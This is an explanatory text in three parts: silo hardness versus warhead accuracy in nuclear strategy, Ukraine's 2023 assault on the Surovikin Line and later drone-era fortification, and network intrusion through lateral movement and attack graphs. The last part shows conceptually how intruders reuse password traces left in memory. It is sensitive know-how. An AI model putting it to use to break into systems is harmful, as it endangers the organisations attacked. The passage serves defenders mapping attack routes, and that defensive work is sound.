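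A one-megaton warhead has a lethal radius of 537 metres against a silo hardened to 1,000 psi. A typical warhead had a CEP of 2,000 metres in the early 1960s and 250 metres by about 1980.

| CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys the 1,000 psi silo | Hardness needed to keep the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 5% | 1,000 psi |
| 1,000 m | 18% | 8,000 psi |
| 500 m | 55% | 64,000 psi |
| 250 m | 96% | 512,000 psi |

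The last column soon stops making sense. At 64,000 psi the lethal radius would be 134 metres, but a one-megaton explosion on the ground digs a crater of about that radius, so a silo at that distance would be at the edge of the crater or in it.

The formula assumes that warheads scatter evenly in all directions, and that the explosion destroys everything inside the lethal radius and nothing outside it. *Notes on Firing Theory* warns that people also apply it where it is "at best approximate", for example when errors along the flight path are much larger than errors to the side. The formula also leaves out missiles that fail in flight. If one missile in five fails, the chance of destroying a silo with one warhead cannot exceed 80 per cent, however accurate the warhead is.

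### From 300 psi to 2,000

By the usual public estimates, the first Minuteman silos could withstand about 300 psi. The Air Force built later ones stronger, and in the 1970s it rebuilt the force to about 2,000 psi by hanging the missiles on better shock absorbers and adding concrete to the doors. That made the silos nearly seven times as hard as the first ones, which cut the lethal radius of a given warhead almost in half. The Soviets halved their CEP more than three times over, and the hardening offset only about one of those halvings.

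The table applies the formula to rounded Western estimates. The Soviet silo's hardness in the last row is an assumption, because estimates of it differed widely.

| Missile | In service | Yield of each warhead | CEP | Silo attacked | Chance of destroying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-7 (Soviet) | 1962 | 5 megatons | 2,700 m | 300 psi | 16% |
| SS-9 (Soviet) | 1967 | 20 megatons | 900 m | 300 psi | 98% |
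| SS-18, later version (Soviet) | about 1980 | 0.5 megatons | 260 m | 2,000 psi | 69% |
| MX (American) | 1986 | 0.3 megatons | 100 m | 5,000 psi | 95% |

To give the SS-18 odds as poor as the SS-7 had, the Americans would have needed silos of about 34,000 psi.

The SS-9 already had a very good chance of destroying a silo in 1967, because its warhead was enormous. But the silos were safe from it mainly because there were too many to target. The United States had 1,054 ICBM silos, counting those for its larger Titan missiles, and the Soviets deployed only about 300 SS-9s.

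In the 1970s both countries began to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The Soviets could put ten warheads on each of their 308 SS-18s, or 3,080 in all, which was enough to send two at every American silo and keep nearly a thousand in reserve. Greater accuracy had made this possible, because a missile can carry ten warheads only if each is fairly small, and a small warhead has to land close to a silo to destroy it.

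Upgrading guidance was also much easier than rebuilding silos. In the late 1970s the Air Force made the Minuteman III considerably more accurate, partly by improving its guidance software.

### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official, and other critics of arms control were warning that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy nearly all the American silos in one attack. They thought an American president would then have little left except submarine missiles, which were then accurate enough to hit cities but not silos. If he used them, the Soviets would destroy American cities in return, so he might give in. Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on closing this "window of vulnerability".

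The formula supports part of the warning. If the Soviets had fired two SS-18 warheads at each of the 1,054 silos and every missile had worked perfectly, about 100 silos would have survived. Without the upgrade to 2,000 psi, probably none would have.

But the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If one warhead in five failed, the number of surviving silos would double to about 210. If the CEP were also 400 metres instead of 260, about 500 silos would survive, nearly half. Nobody in Washington knew the Soviet CEP that precisely. In 1985 the CIA concluded that another Soviet missile, the SS-19, was considerably less accurate than it had thought. Neither country had ever fired a missile over the North Pole at the other. Small errors in their maps of the earth's gravity could have shifted all the warheads in the same direction, and test flights on other routes might not have revealed the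 problem.

The Soviets would also have had to avoid *fratricide*, in which the first warhead to explode destroys or deflects the next. The second warhead aimed at each silo would have had to fly through radiation, a blast wave and then a column of dust and rock. Planners could try to reduce the risk by timing the warheads carefully, but they could not rehearse an attack with two thousand of them.

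The Americans could also have launched their missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived, leaving the warheads to hit a thousand empty silos. This option, called *launch under attack*, depends on early-warning satellites and radars, and on a president who decides within minutes. On 9 November 1979 someone at the American warning centre in Colorado ran a training tape on a live system, and for several minutes the displays showed a mass Soviet attack. A country that relies on launching quickly can harden its silos less, but a false alarm like that could start a war.

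Even a perfect attack on the silos would have left most American warheads untouched, because fewer than a quarter were on ICBMs and about half were on submarines. Nitze was right that the silos were becoming vulnerable, but his conclusion that the Soviets could exploit this was much weaker. They would have had to risk their country on untested timing, a guess about how an American president would react, and the hope that he would not launch first.

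### Where to put the MX

The United States had meanwhile designed a new missile, the MX, with ten accurate warheads. If it were based in an ordinary silo, two Soviet warheads could have destroyed all ten. The Air Force and its advisers studied dozens of other ways to base it.

In 1979 President Jimmy Carter chose to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Utah and Nevada. Trucks would secretly move each missile among 23 shelters. The Soviets would need at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of hitting all 200 missiles, and the shelters did not have to be especially hard. But the plan would work only if the missiles' positions stayed secret for decades and the Soviets could not add warheads more cheaply than the Americans could add shelters. The treaty that would have limited Soviet warheads never came into force. Ranchers and the Mormon church also opposed the plan, and Reagan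 cancelled it in October 1981.

A year later Reagan proposed almost the opposite, a plan called Dense Pack. It would have put 100 MX missiles in very hard silos in Wyoming, only about 550 metres apart. The designers wanted fratricide to protect the missiles, meaning that the first Soviet warheads to explode would wreck those close behind. Surviving MX missiles could then launch before the Soviets could attack again.

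Dense Pack used the attacker's weakness as a defence, but the Soviets would have had years to study the layout. They might have set the warheads to explode at the same instant, or exploded warheads at intervals high above the field to keep the missiles from launching. Three of the five Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed the scheme, and Congress refused to pay for it in December 1982.

Reagan then appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, a plan much like the one critics had long called pointless. It also recommended a small mobile missile with a single warhead, so that no single target would be worth two enemy warheads.

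The commission reasoned that the Soviets would have to attack both the silos and the bomber bases. Soviet submarines near the coast could hit the bases in perhaps fifteen minutes, but only ICBMs were accurate enough for the silos, and they took thirty. If the Soviets launched everything at once, the bases would be hit first, and the president would have about fifteen minutes to fire the American ICBMs before the silos were hit. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, the bombers would have half an hour's warning and could take off. So the silos and bombers helped protect each other, even though the silos were vulnerable.

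This was a better answer than adding more concrete, although it still relied on quick decisions. Congress paid for only 50 MX missiles. The first went on alert in old Minuteman silos in 1986, and the Air Force retired the last in 2005. The small mobile missile never entered service.

### The new fuze and the argument over counterforce

Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is steadily making it harder for countries to protect and hide their nuclear weapons. *Counterforce* means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. They think accurate warheads have made hardening much less useful, and that better sensors are doing the same to concealment. They want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal.

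A new fuze has made American submarine warheads better at destroying silos. Warheads come down at a slant, so one that flies slightly too far passes over the silo before it hits the ground beyond. The new fuze estimates the error during the descent and sets off the warhead higher up, while it is still close enough to destroy the silo. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017), in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*, calculate that the fuze, which did not require a new missile design, roughly tripled the killing power of the existing American missile force.

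The fuze also weakens the Scowcroft argument for opponents of the United States. In 1983 ICBMs could destroy silos but arrived later than submarine missiles, which could not. American submarine missiles can now destroy silos and still arrive sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* raises the concern that other nuclear powers will see the submarines as first-strike weapons and plan for the worst.

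In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019) make the good objection that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines are becoming vulnerable. Without such a reason, no attacker could expect to disarm the United States, however many silos it destroyed. The objection is weaker for countries with few or noisy submarines. The older objections also still apply. Some missiles will fail, some warheads may interfere with each other, and the defender may launch first. Higher accuracy reduces the risk of interference, because an attacker needs fewer warheads for each silo, but it does not stop the defender from launching first.

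Accuracy may eventually make nuclear warheads unnecessary for destroying silos. By the cube-root rule, a ton of ordinary explosive would have a lethal radius of about four metres against a silo hardened to 2,000 psi, and some guided weapons land that close. This estimate is unreliable because it extends a rule for megaton explosions down to one ton. Snyder (2024) approaches the problem more carefully in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, comparing the ground motion from nuclear explosions with that from conventional earth-penetrating weapons to find how close a conventional weapon must explode to disable the missile.

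### What a vulnerable silo is still worth

The United States now keeps 400 Minuteman III missiles, each with one warhead, in 450 silos, according to New Atlas' *US Air Force breaks ground on next-gen nuclear missile silo*. An enemy who sent two warheads at every silo would use 900 to destroy at most 400. In 1980 the exchange favoured the attacker, because one SS-18 carried enough warheads to attack five silos. The Americans changed this mostly by taking warheads off their own missiles, which cost far less than hardening the silos.

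Russia has enough warheads to use 900 on the silos, though that is about half of what it has deployed on its long-range forces. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 600 in all, which is too few. If China reaches 1,000 by 2030, as the Pentagon expects, it could attack the silos with two warheads each and have about 100 left to face the American submarines and bombers. A small attack would be pointless for any country, since twenty warheads could destroy at most twenty silos.

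Crews in neighbouring underground launch centres can launch each other's missiles, and so can a crew in an aircraft. The Air Force arranged this because an attacker could otherwise save warheads by targeting the centres instead of the missiles, since there is only one centre for every ten missiles.

The silos are still useful, then, mostly because an enemy would have to use many warheads to destroy them. Critics point out that those warheads would explode on the ground in the middle of the United States and spread fallout over the states downwind. The silos also give the president a reason to launch early. These are serious drawbacks, and a country with safe submarines may reasonably decide that it does not need silos as well. But a defence that an enemy can destroy still has some value if destroying it would use up most of his weapons.

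Uncertainty adds to deterrence. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school of thought which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. The estimates for 1980 fit this view rather well, since a Soviet planner who could not tell whether 100 or 500 missiles would survive had good reason to worry about either number.

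### New silos in Wyoming and Xinjiang

The US Air Force had planned to put its next ICBM, the Sentinel, into the old Minuteman silos, but it found many of them too decayed or too expensive to upgrade, and in 2025 it decided to dig new ones. Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, reports that it will replace all 450 silos one for one, with up to 120 of the new ones on land it does not yet own.

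Northrop Grumman, the contractor, began building a prototype silo in Utah in March 2026, using factory-made concrete sections that workers can assemble on site. In *Delivering deterrence* (2026), the U.S. Air Force says it expects the first missiles to be ready in the early 2030s. Airforce Technology's *Construction of Sentinel ICBM silo prototype begins in Utah* reports that the programme is expected to last until 2075. OKDiario's *Más de 9.600 km de alcance y Mach 23* puts the cost at $140.9 billion, 81 per cent above the earlier estimate, but that figure may change because the Air Force has not finished a new estimate.

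The published reasons for building new silos are dampness, old copper cables, cramped rooms and a larger missile. Nobody claims that the new concrete will keep up with fifty more years of improvements in accuracy, and the Air Force is holding public meetings about where the silos will go. The silos' value in absorbing enemy warheads depends on their number and spacing, and an enemy gains little by knowing either.

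China had about 20 ICBM silos for most of its nuclear history. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it has built about 320 more in three desert fields since 2020. The Tribune's *Chinas opaque nuclear-weapon ambitions raise red flags* (2026) lists 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, while a table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists 110 at Yumen and 120 at Hami. China is also increasing the number of silos for its older liquid-fuelled missiles from 18 to about 50.

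Some American officials see the new fields as part of a drive for parity with the United States. Zhang, who works from Chinese sources, thinks China's leaders mainly feared that American warheads and missile defences could together neutralise their small force. The large number of silos fits his account, because the United States would need 640 warheads, slightly more than China's whole arsenal, to put two on each of the 320 silos.

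China has not filled all its silos. The Pentagon believes it has "likely loaded more than 100", according to a report quoted by Breaking Defense (2025). *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) puts the share at about a third. If the Americans cannot tell which silos are full, they would have to use about six warheads for each missile. Carter's plan was similar, but with 23 shelters for each missile instead of three silos. China may simply be filling the silos slowly, in which case the advantage will shrink as more missiles arrive.

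Another explanation, from the Pentagon, is that China intends to launch the missiles in its new silos before enemy warheads land. Andrew Erickson (2025) summarises the Pentagon's estimate that Chinese satellites can detect an ICBM within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. That would leave China's leaders roughly 25 minutes to respond to an ICBM, and perhaps ten to respond to a missile from a nearby submarine. China would then face the same risk of a false alarm that the Americans faced in 1979.

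China is adding launch pads for truck-mounted missiles to its silos. Torode, Chen and Kawoosa (2026), in *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos*, used satellite images to trace a network of new military sites in the same desert as the silos. The Tribune describes two of them, 140 and 230 kilometres from Hami, each with more than 80 concrete pads. Because the trucks can move, an attacker has to find them at the time of the strike, whereas a silo can be targeted years in advance.

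## What did the Surovikin Line show about fortification in a war full of drones?

In the summer of 2023 Ukraine attacked the Surovikin Line, a belt of Russian trenches, ditches and minefields named after the general who began it. Ukraine failed to break through, even though the line had been visible on satellite images for months. Since then, drones have made long open trenches so dangerous that small hidden positions have replaced many of them.

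### What the Russians built

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through near Kharkiv, where some Russian units had only a fifth of their full strength. In November the Russians gave up the city of Kherson. General Sergei Surovikin, who then commanded the invasion, ordered defence lines built across the occupied territories. According to the retired Australian general Mick Ryan, the lines were first meant to stop the Ukrainians from overwhelming exhausted Russian troops. Surovikin lost his command in January 2023, but construction continued.

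The Russians dug most heavily in the Zaporizhzhia region, because a Ukrainian advance to the coast there would cut the land route from Russia to Crimea. CSIS's *Ukraine's Offensive Operations*, a satellite survey by a Washington research institute, describes the works outside the town of Mykhailivka. An attacker from the north would first reach a ditch too wide for vehicles. Three rows of "dragon's teeth", concrete pyramids that stop tanks, stood about 500 metres further on. Soldiers in an infantry trench 250 metres behind them could shoot at anyone trying to cross the obstacles. A second ditch and more dragon's teeth lay behind the trench.

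Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024), in *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), count three such lines on Ukraine's main route of attack, together about 30 kilometres deep. The Russians had 105,000 troops, about 470 tanks and more than 720 guns available to defend that route. Kofman and Lee (2023), in *Perseverance and Adaptation*, studied one regiment, the 291st, which held about 11 kilometres of front around the village of Robotyne. Reinforcements had brought it from its normal three infantry battalions to the equivalent of six or more, so it could man a second layer of defences and rest tired units.

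### The plan and the first assault

The Ukrainian plan called for 12 brigades. Three would keep Russian forces busy in the east. Three armoured brigades would break through on a 30-kilometre front, and three mechanised brigades would follow them and isolate the town of Tokmak within seven days. The last three would drive on to Melitopol. If the Ukrainians moved that fast, they would have to beat only six Russian regiments, about 30 per cent of the force in the sector, before the rest could join the fight.

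By June Ukraine did not have the force the plan required. Its new formations were short of armoured vehicles, and most of the men were recent recruits. The planners went ahead, hoping that a violent first blow would make the Russians run, as they had near Kharkiv.

The main assault was supposed to begin on the night of 3 June. Some Ukrainian units fired on each other by mistake, and others ran into obstacles their own side had laid. The attack began after dawn, about three hours after the opening bombardment.

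Engineers clear a path through a minefield by firing a rocket that pulls a line of explosives over it. The blast opens a lane a few metres wide and roughly 100 metres long. Many of the Ukrainians' lanes stopped short of the minefield's far edge. When the Russians knocked out the first vehicle in a lane, those behind had no room to turn, and any that tried to drive round it hit mines. Russian artillery then shelled the stranded column. The corps leading the attack had only ten mine-clearing vehicles, which overheated after long use, and Russian missile crews aimed at them first.

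*Stormbreak* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023) follows one of these attacks at the village of Novodarivka. On 4 June, Ukrainian engineers blew two lanes six metres wide through the narrowest part of the minefield. Armoured trucks following tanks down the first lane sank into boggy ground, and two hidden Russian tanks came out and destroyed the column. A second company tried the other lane, drifted off it under fire and lost every vehicle to mines. Many of the infantry survived because their Western vehicles protected them well. Some reached the village, but clearing it took another week.

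The next attack, near Rivnopil, went much better. Two borrowed tanks fired from the front behind smoke, and a platoon pretended to attack from the east. When the Russians shifted to meet it, another platoon rushed the trenches from the west. Ukrainian losses were light. But capturing the two villages had taken two weeks, and each successful advance had gained about a kilometre.

By early September the Ukrainians had taken Robotyne and advanced about ten kilometres. Some soldiers had got past the first anti-tank obstacles of the main line near Verbove, though perhaps only on foot. The Ukrainians had still not reached Tokmak, and by mid-September commanders no longer expected to take it.

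### Why knowing the line did not help

Ukrainian planners considered five routes, and each had a serious drawback.

| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| East, around Bakhmut | most room to manoeuvre | nothing there that would change the war |
| South across the Dnipro river | avoids much of the line | very hard to supply an army across the water |
| South along the Dnipro, through Vasylivka | avoids the densest defences, and many officers knew the ground | two river crossings, a narrow front and a nuclear power plant nearby |
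| Orikhiv to Tokmak and Melitopol | cuts the land route to Crimea | slightly the densest defences |
| Velyka Novosilka to Berdyansk | also cuts the land route | much further to go |

The Ukrainians had no easy alternative route comparable to the skylight in the warehouse example. The Dnipro protected one side, and the Russians had fortified the rest of the front well enough that going around would have been about as hard as going through. After the main offensive had failed, the Ukrainians did get men across the Dnipro at Krynky. For about three days they could have sent many more, but they decided not to because they could not have kept those troops supplied.

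The Russians also made their minefields harder to breach during the offensive. Their doctrine had called for fields about 120 metres deep, but after the first clashes they aimed for up to 500 metres, which would take at least five explosive charges to clear, used one after another under fire. They also stacked anti-tank mines, because a tank with a plough could sometimes survive three single mines. Kofman and Lee report stacks of three. The Russians did not have enough mines to do this everywhere, so they added home-made bombs and laid the fields irregularly. This made the fields thinner in places but harder to map, and even Russian plans no longer showed exactly where the mines were. When Ukrainian engineers cleared a lane, Russian artillery could scatter new mines into it.

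The Russians also fought hard for the ground in front of their best fortifications. They hid missile teams in tree lines to hit Ukrainian vehicles from the side, counterattacked lost positions, and rigged their own trenches to explode after the Ukrainians moved in. Kofman and Lee think this was partly a mistake, since it exposed Russian troops to Ukrainian artillery when they could have fallen back and inflicted losses on the attackers at each line in turn. Because of this forward defense, most of the fighting took place at the first line, and most of the dragon's teeth in the famous photographs were never really tested.

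Drones made it hard to surprise anyone. Ukrainian supply trucks had to use the few lanes through the mines, so Russian drone crews knew where to wait. Other Russian drones hunted Ukrainian guns, so the guns could not move up to support the advance. Watling and colleagues think such weapons helped defenders more than attackers in 2023. Defenders move less than attackers, who have to leave cover to advance, so a defender's drone pilots can more easily tell their own troops from the enemy. Those pilots also operate close to their own antennas.

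But the Russians knew what was coming mainly for reasons other than drones. Secret American documents had leaked, and Ukrainian and Western officials had talked about the offensive for months. Only a couple of brigades had enough equipment to lead it, so the Russians could learn a lot by watching those. They also needed troops to act on what they knew. Near Kharkiv in 2022 they had seen the Ukrainian build-up but had none to send. Between that autumn and June 2023 the Russian force in Ukraine grew from about 200,000 to 420,000, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in outcome was due to concrete and mines and how much to the extra troops.

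### Could a better-prepared attack have worked?

Watling and colleagues mostly blame the mismatch between the plan and the army that carried it out. Ukraine's partners took about four months to decide what equipment to send. They had identified minefields and Russian helicopters as major problems in war games, but were still delivering mine-clearing vehicles in August, and the missiles that could hit helicopter bases came in October. Ukraine put recruits in the lead and left many experienced troops elsewhere. Watling and colleagues believe Ukraine could have reached Tokmak if it had carried out the original plan with all the planned brigades and at the intended speed. They wrote the report with the Ukrainian General Staff and say it is not impartial, although it severely criticises Ukrainian planning.

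Kofman and Lee agree that training was poor and equipment was lacking, but they doubt that larger attacks would have gone better. A Ukrainian brigade usually attacked with only two or three companies, and sending several battalions at once would probably have caused more confusion. They think any army would have struggled there without control of the air. They also think Ukraine committed too many experienced troops around Bakhmut. Watling and colleagues think this mattered less for the southern attack, because the narrow front had little room for more men or guns.

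Other analyses offer broader explanations. CSIS's *Seizing the Initiative in Ukraine* compares rates of advance since the First World War and concludes that defenders have the advantage in this war. European Security & Defence's *Russia's defence in depth and Soviet doctrine* (2024) cites reports that Western instructors did not understand how the Russians would defend.

The shortages and poor training explain the heavy losses of the first week very well. The success at Rivnopil suggests that better tactics would have saved many vehicles. But even that attack took days to prepare and gained only a short distance, so the Russians had time to lay new mines behind it. Later fighting also suggests that attacking is now very hard. Russia has had more men and guns than Ukraine, but it has not quickly broken through Ukrainian defences either.

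### The front since 2024

The attackers in 2023 could still gather a column of vehicles, but by late 2026 that had become very difficult. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) describes a band about 10 to 20 miles wide along the front in which drones may attack anything that moves. One Ukrainian group took four hours to walk a kilometre because the men had to hide each time they heard a drone. Darkness does not protect them, since the drones carry heat-sensing cameras.

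A long trench is a poor place to hide from such drones. In *The Strange Transformation of the Front Line in Ukraine*, Maurin (2026) compares two Ukrainian positions near Pokrovsk in January 2025. One was an open trench 80 metres long with a couple of bunkers, and the Russians knew where it was. The first eight men he describes entering it were dead, wounded or otherwise out of the fight in less than a day, and the next four lasted under ten minutes. A few hundred metres away, six riflemen in two covered holes under the trees held out against the same assault for ten days, while a drone brought them water and ammunition.

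Maurin concludes that any position the enemy can know about in advance is a serious liability. His evidence is a single fight, as he admits, and the two positions differed in more than their visibility. But much of the front now looks like his second position. In many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile, mostly underground in groups of two to four. They watch for Russians and report them to drone crews further back, who do most of the killing. These posts are mainly there to give warning, whereas the Israelis on the Suez Canal never settled whether their strongpoints were for that or for stopping an army.

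Three posts to a mile would leave gaps of about 500 metres, and a few men on foot can slip through them, especially in fog or under tree cover. In August 2025 Russian soldiers got up to 20 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines near Dobropillia, according to *Ukraine, Russia set stage for climax of Battle of Donbas* (Kyiv Independent, 2026). Russia took Pokrovsk later that year by sending in many small groups supported by drones, artillery and heavy glide bombs, and used the same method to overrun much of Kostiantynivka in mid-2026. At the end of November a Ukrainian brigade near Lyman was still reporting groups of two to four soldiers, according to *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* (Vivdych, 2026).

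Attackers can get round a fixed defence this way, but only slowly and with heavy losses. Three men who have walked past a Ukrainian post cannot bring tanks with them, and they soon run out of food and ammunition. Russia's net gains were largely flat in 2026 despite heavy casualties. In Kostiantynivka, Ukrainian soldiers also stayed behind among the Russians, which made it hard for Russia to move its drone crews into the city. Some of these Ukrainians had been there for most of the year and had little chance of rescue if wounded.

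### Nets over the roads

Ukraine still builds fixed defences, but many of them now protect supply roads. Since April 2025 its army has hung nets over and beside roads near the front to catch small drones before they reach a vehicle. Centrum.cz's *Ukrajina natahuje nad silnice sítě, chrání už 1 184 km tras* (2026) reports that crews put up 534 kilometres in 2025 and 1,184 in the first seven months of 2026. The defence ministry later reported a total of more than 2,200 kilometres, according to UNN's *More than 2,200 km of anti-drone protection has been installed*.

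The target for the end of 2026 was 4,000 kilometres. In May the defence minister put the pace at 8.5 kilometres a day, and at that rate the remaining 1,800 kilometres would take about seven months. The nets also need constant repair, and in July alone crews restored more than 16 kilometres of netting. The ministry calls the nets one layer of protection and does not claim that they stop every drone.

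In October 2026 Ukraine's government approved a strategy for its defensive lines through 2028. The strategy makes anti-drone road nets a regular part of fortification, according to Mukhina's *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard* (2026). Fakti's *The Distance from Kyiv to Paris* reports that it also sets common standards for other fortifications, requires digital records of them, and provides for regular changes to the plans as the fighting changes. This is a sensible response to how quickly good trenches became inadequate, although the strategy's approval is little evidence of how well the army will carry it out.

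### New lines in the Baltic states and Poland

In January 2024, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed to build a Baltic Defence Line along their borders with Russia and Belarus. Each country pays for its own part. The line's main purpose is to slow an invader until allied forces arrive.

Estonia plans to build up to 600 concrete bunkers along about 100 kilometres of border by the end of 2027, to shelter soldiers from artillery. After disputes over contracts, it had finished 28 by the end of October 2026, and would have to build about 40 a month to reach 600 on time. UA.News' *First bunkers of Baltic Defense Line completed near Narva* puts the cost at nearly €60 million. Latvia plans to spend €303 million by 2029. It has dug about 4 kilometres of anti-tank ditch and plans 89 kilometres of obstacles in the first two stages, according to Fakti's *Latvia and Estonia dig trenches and build bunkers*.

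Poland announced a larger programme, East Shield, in May 2024. It set aside 10 billion złoty (about €2.3 billion) to put obstacles, shelters, sensors and anti-drone equipment along its borders with Belarus and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad by 2028. The government wants to deter an attack, slow an invader and make it easier for Polish troops to move.

Humanitarian groups object to the 2025 decision by Poland and the Baltic states to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which can kill civilians for decades after a war. The mines would make the obstacles much harder to clear, as the fighting in Zaporizhzhia showed, but people living near the border would be most at risk later.

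Critics of fixed defences can also point out that Russia has years to map every bunker, which by Maurin's rule makes each one a liability. Estonia has partly answered this by keeping thousands of dragon's teeth in storage until they are needed, so an enemy can't plan around their positions in advance. But the army may not have time to place them, and an Estonian engineering inspector says the reason for building in peacetime is that there would be too little time after an invasion.

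Latvia will leave some stretches of its border without obstacles because swamps, lakes and dense forest already hinder heavy vehicles. The French trusted the Ardennes for similar reasons. Forest may stop a tank column but does little against groups of three men on foot, so somebody has to watch it.

Estonia intends to rely on more than its bunkers. It is moving a brigade to within about 50 kilometres of Russia and has ordered rocket launchers with a range of up to 300 kilometres, according to Antena 3's *Noi măsuri în Estonia, de teama unui posibil război cu Rusia*. The bunkers' total cost is about 2.5 per cent of Estonia's annual defence spending, which leaves plenty of money for the forces behind them.

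### When a known line holds

The Egyptians knew the Bar-Lev Line at least as well as the Ukrainians knew the Surovikin Line, and they got through it in hours. The most important difference was the force defending each line. Most of the Israeli tanks were not in position, so the Egyptians could wash away the sand with little interference. In Zaporizhzhia, Russian guns, missiles and helicopters covered the minefields from the first morning. A ditch or minefield gives defenders time to shoot, so it is of little use if no defenders are there.

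The Russians also kept changing the obstacle. A Ukrainian engineer who had learned to clear a 120-metre minefield in May faced a different problem in July. If the Russians had left their mines as they were, the Ukrainians might have found a routine for getting through them, as they did for attacking trenches at Rivnopil. The Egyptians, by contrast, had years to practise against an Israeli sand wall that stayed much the same.

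Covering fire and deeper minefields would have helped the Russians little if Ukraine had had an easy way round. The forts in Lorraine had guns and crews, but the Germans still won the campaign by going through the Ardennes. The Russians were lucky to have a wide river on one side, but they also fortified and manned the other routes. Guarding those routes is harder for a country with a long border and a small army, which is why the Baltic governments count on allies arriving before an invader finds the gaps.

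## How do intruders get round a computer network's defences, and can defenders map the routes first?

Intruders often get past a company's outer defences by taking over an ordinary employee's account or computer, and then work inwards from one machine to the next. Defenders can map many of these inner routes in advance, because most depend on permissions the company has granted. But the map always has gaps, and it begins to go out of date as soon as somebody logs on or changes jobs.

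### Trusting everyone inside

Companies traditionally protected their networks like walled towns. A firewall at the edge blocks unwanted connections from the internet, staff working from home connect through an encrypted link, and an alarm system monitors the traffic. This perimeter model treats everything inside the network as trustworthy, as *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks* (2026) points out.

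That assumption fails once an intruder holds one valid account, perhaps by tricking an employee into revealing her password or opening a file that gives him control of her computer. His traffic then looks like hers, and he can often reach much of the network. Zero Networks' *80% of Enterprise Servers Are Wide Open Once Attackers Get Inside* (2026) reports that in 312 company networks, an intruder could reach 80 per cent of the servers from anywhere inside. Zero Networks sells products that restrict such access, so it has an interest in a high figure.

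The first computer an intruder controls rarely holds what he wants, so he moves to other computers or accounts. This is called *lateral movement*, and it doesn't always require a software flaw. When someone logs on to a Windows computer, it keeps a scrambled form of their password in memory. An intruder who controls the computer may be able to steal the scrambled password and use it to log on elsewhere as that person. If that person is an administrator, the intruder can then take over more computers and search them for more passwords.

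### Capita, March 2023

Capita runs pension schemes and other office services for British employers and public bodies. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, describes in its *Penalty Notice* (2025) how intruders moved through Capita's network in nine days.

At 07:52 on 22 March, a Capita employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Security software raised a high-priority alert eight minutes later, but nobody dealt with it for 58 hours. Capita's target was one hour, according to ITPro's *Capita fined £14 million after it 'failed to ensure the security'*. At 12:21 the same day, the intruders logged on with a domain administrator account, one of the most powerful kinds in a Windows network. Capita could not establish how they got it, but the ICO thinks they probably used password traces in memory. If staff had met the target, they would have had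 more than three hours to stop the intruders before that logon.

When Capita isolated the first computer on 24 March, the intruders already had access to other parts of its network. They explored it over the next few days and gained some control of at least eight domains, or separately managed sections. They copied nearly a terabyte of data, including records on 6.66 million people. On 31 March they tried to infect at least 1,057 machines with ransomware, which scrambles files until the owner pays.

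Capita had not divided its administrator accounts into tiers. In a tiered network, the most powerful accounts can log on only to the most important machines, so they leave no passwords on ordinary ones. Testers whom Capita allowed to attack parts of its network had reported the lack of tiers at least three times since August 2022, but its business units handled such reports separately. One unit fixed the problem on 22 March 2023, the day of the break-in, and another still had not. The ICO fined Capita £14 million.

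### Lists and graphs

John Lambert of Microsoft wrote in 2015 that "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs," and that attackers would win as long as this was true. A company that ranks its machines by importance may put a server shared by ordinary staff near the bottom. In Lambert's example, hundreds of people log on to such a server, and an intruder who controls it can steal the passwords of two users who administer two other machines. On those machines the intruder finds the passwords of two administrators of the company's most valuable system. The shared server therefore needs as much protection as that system does.

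An *attack graph* shows all such routes together. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, define it as

*G* = (*S*, *τ*, *S₀*, *Sₛ*, *L*).

*S* is the set of nodes. Each node is a possible state of the whole network, and *L* lists the facts that are true in each state, such as which machines the intruder controls. *τ* is the set of edges, and each edge is a single attack step that takes the network from one state to another. A step has *preconditions*, which are facts that must be true before the intruder can take it, and effects, which are true afterwards. For example, logging on to a server may require both a password and an open connection, and the effect is that the intruder controls the server. *S₀* contains the states in which the intruder can start, and *Sₛ* contains those in which he has reached his goal. An attack is any path from a state in *S₀* to a state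 in *Sₛ*.

Work on Windows accounts mostly uses a simpler graph, with one node for each account or machine. An edge from one node to another means that anyone who controls the first can gain control of the second, so each step has only one precondition.

### An example with eight nodes

Suppose an intruder has taken over a clerk's account and wants the payroll database. The simpler kind of graph might have these ten edges:

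| Edge | From | To | Why the intruder can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk's account | Shared server | the clerk has administrator rights there |
| 2 | Clerk's account | Help-desk computer | the clerk has administrator rights there |
| 3 | Clerk's account | Print server | the clerk has administrator rights there |
| 4 | Shared server | Backup account | the backup account logs on there |
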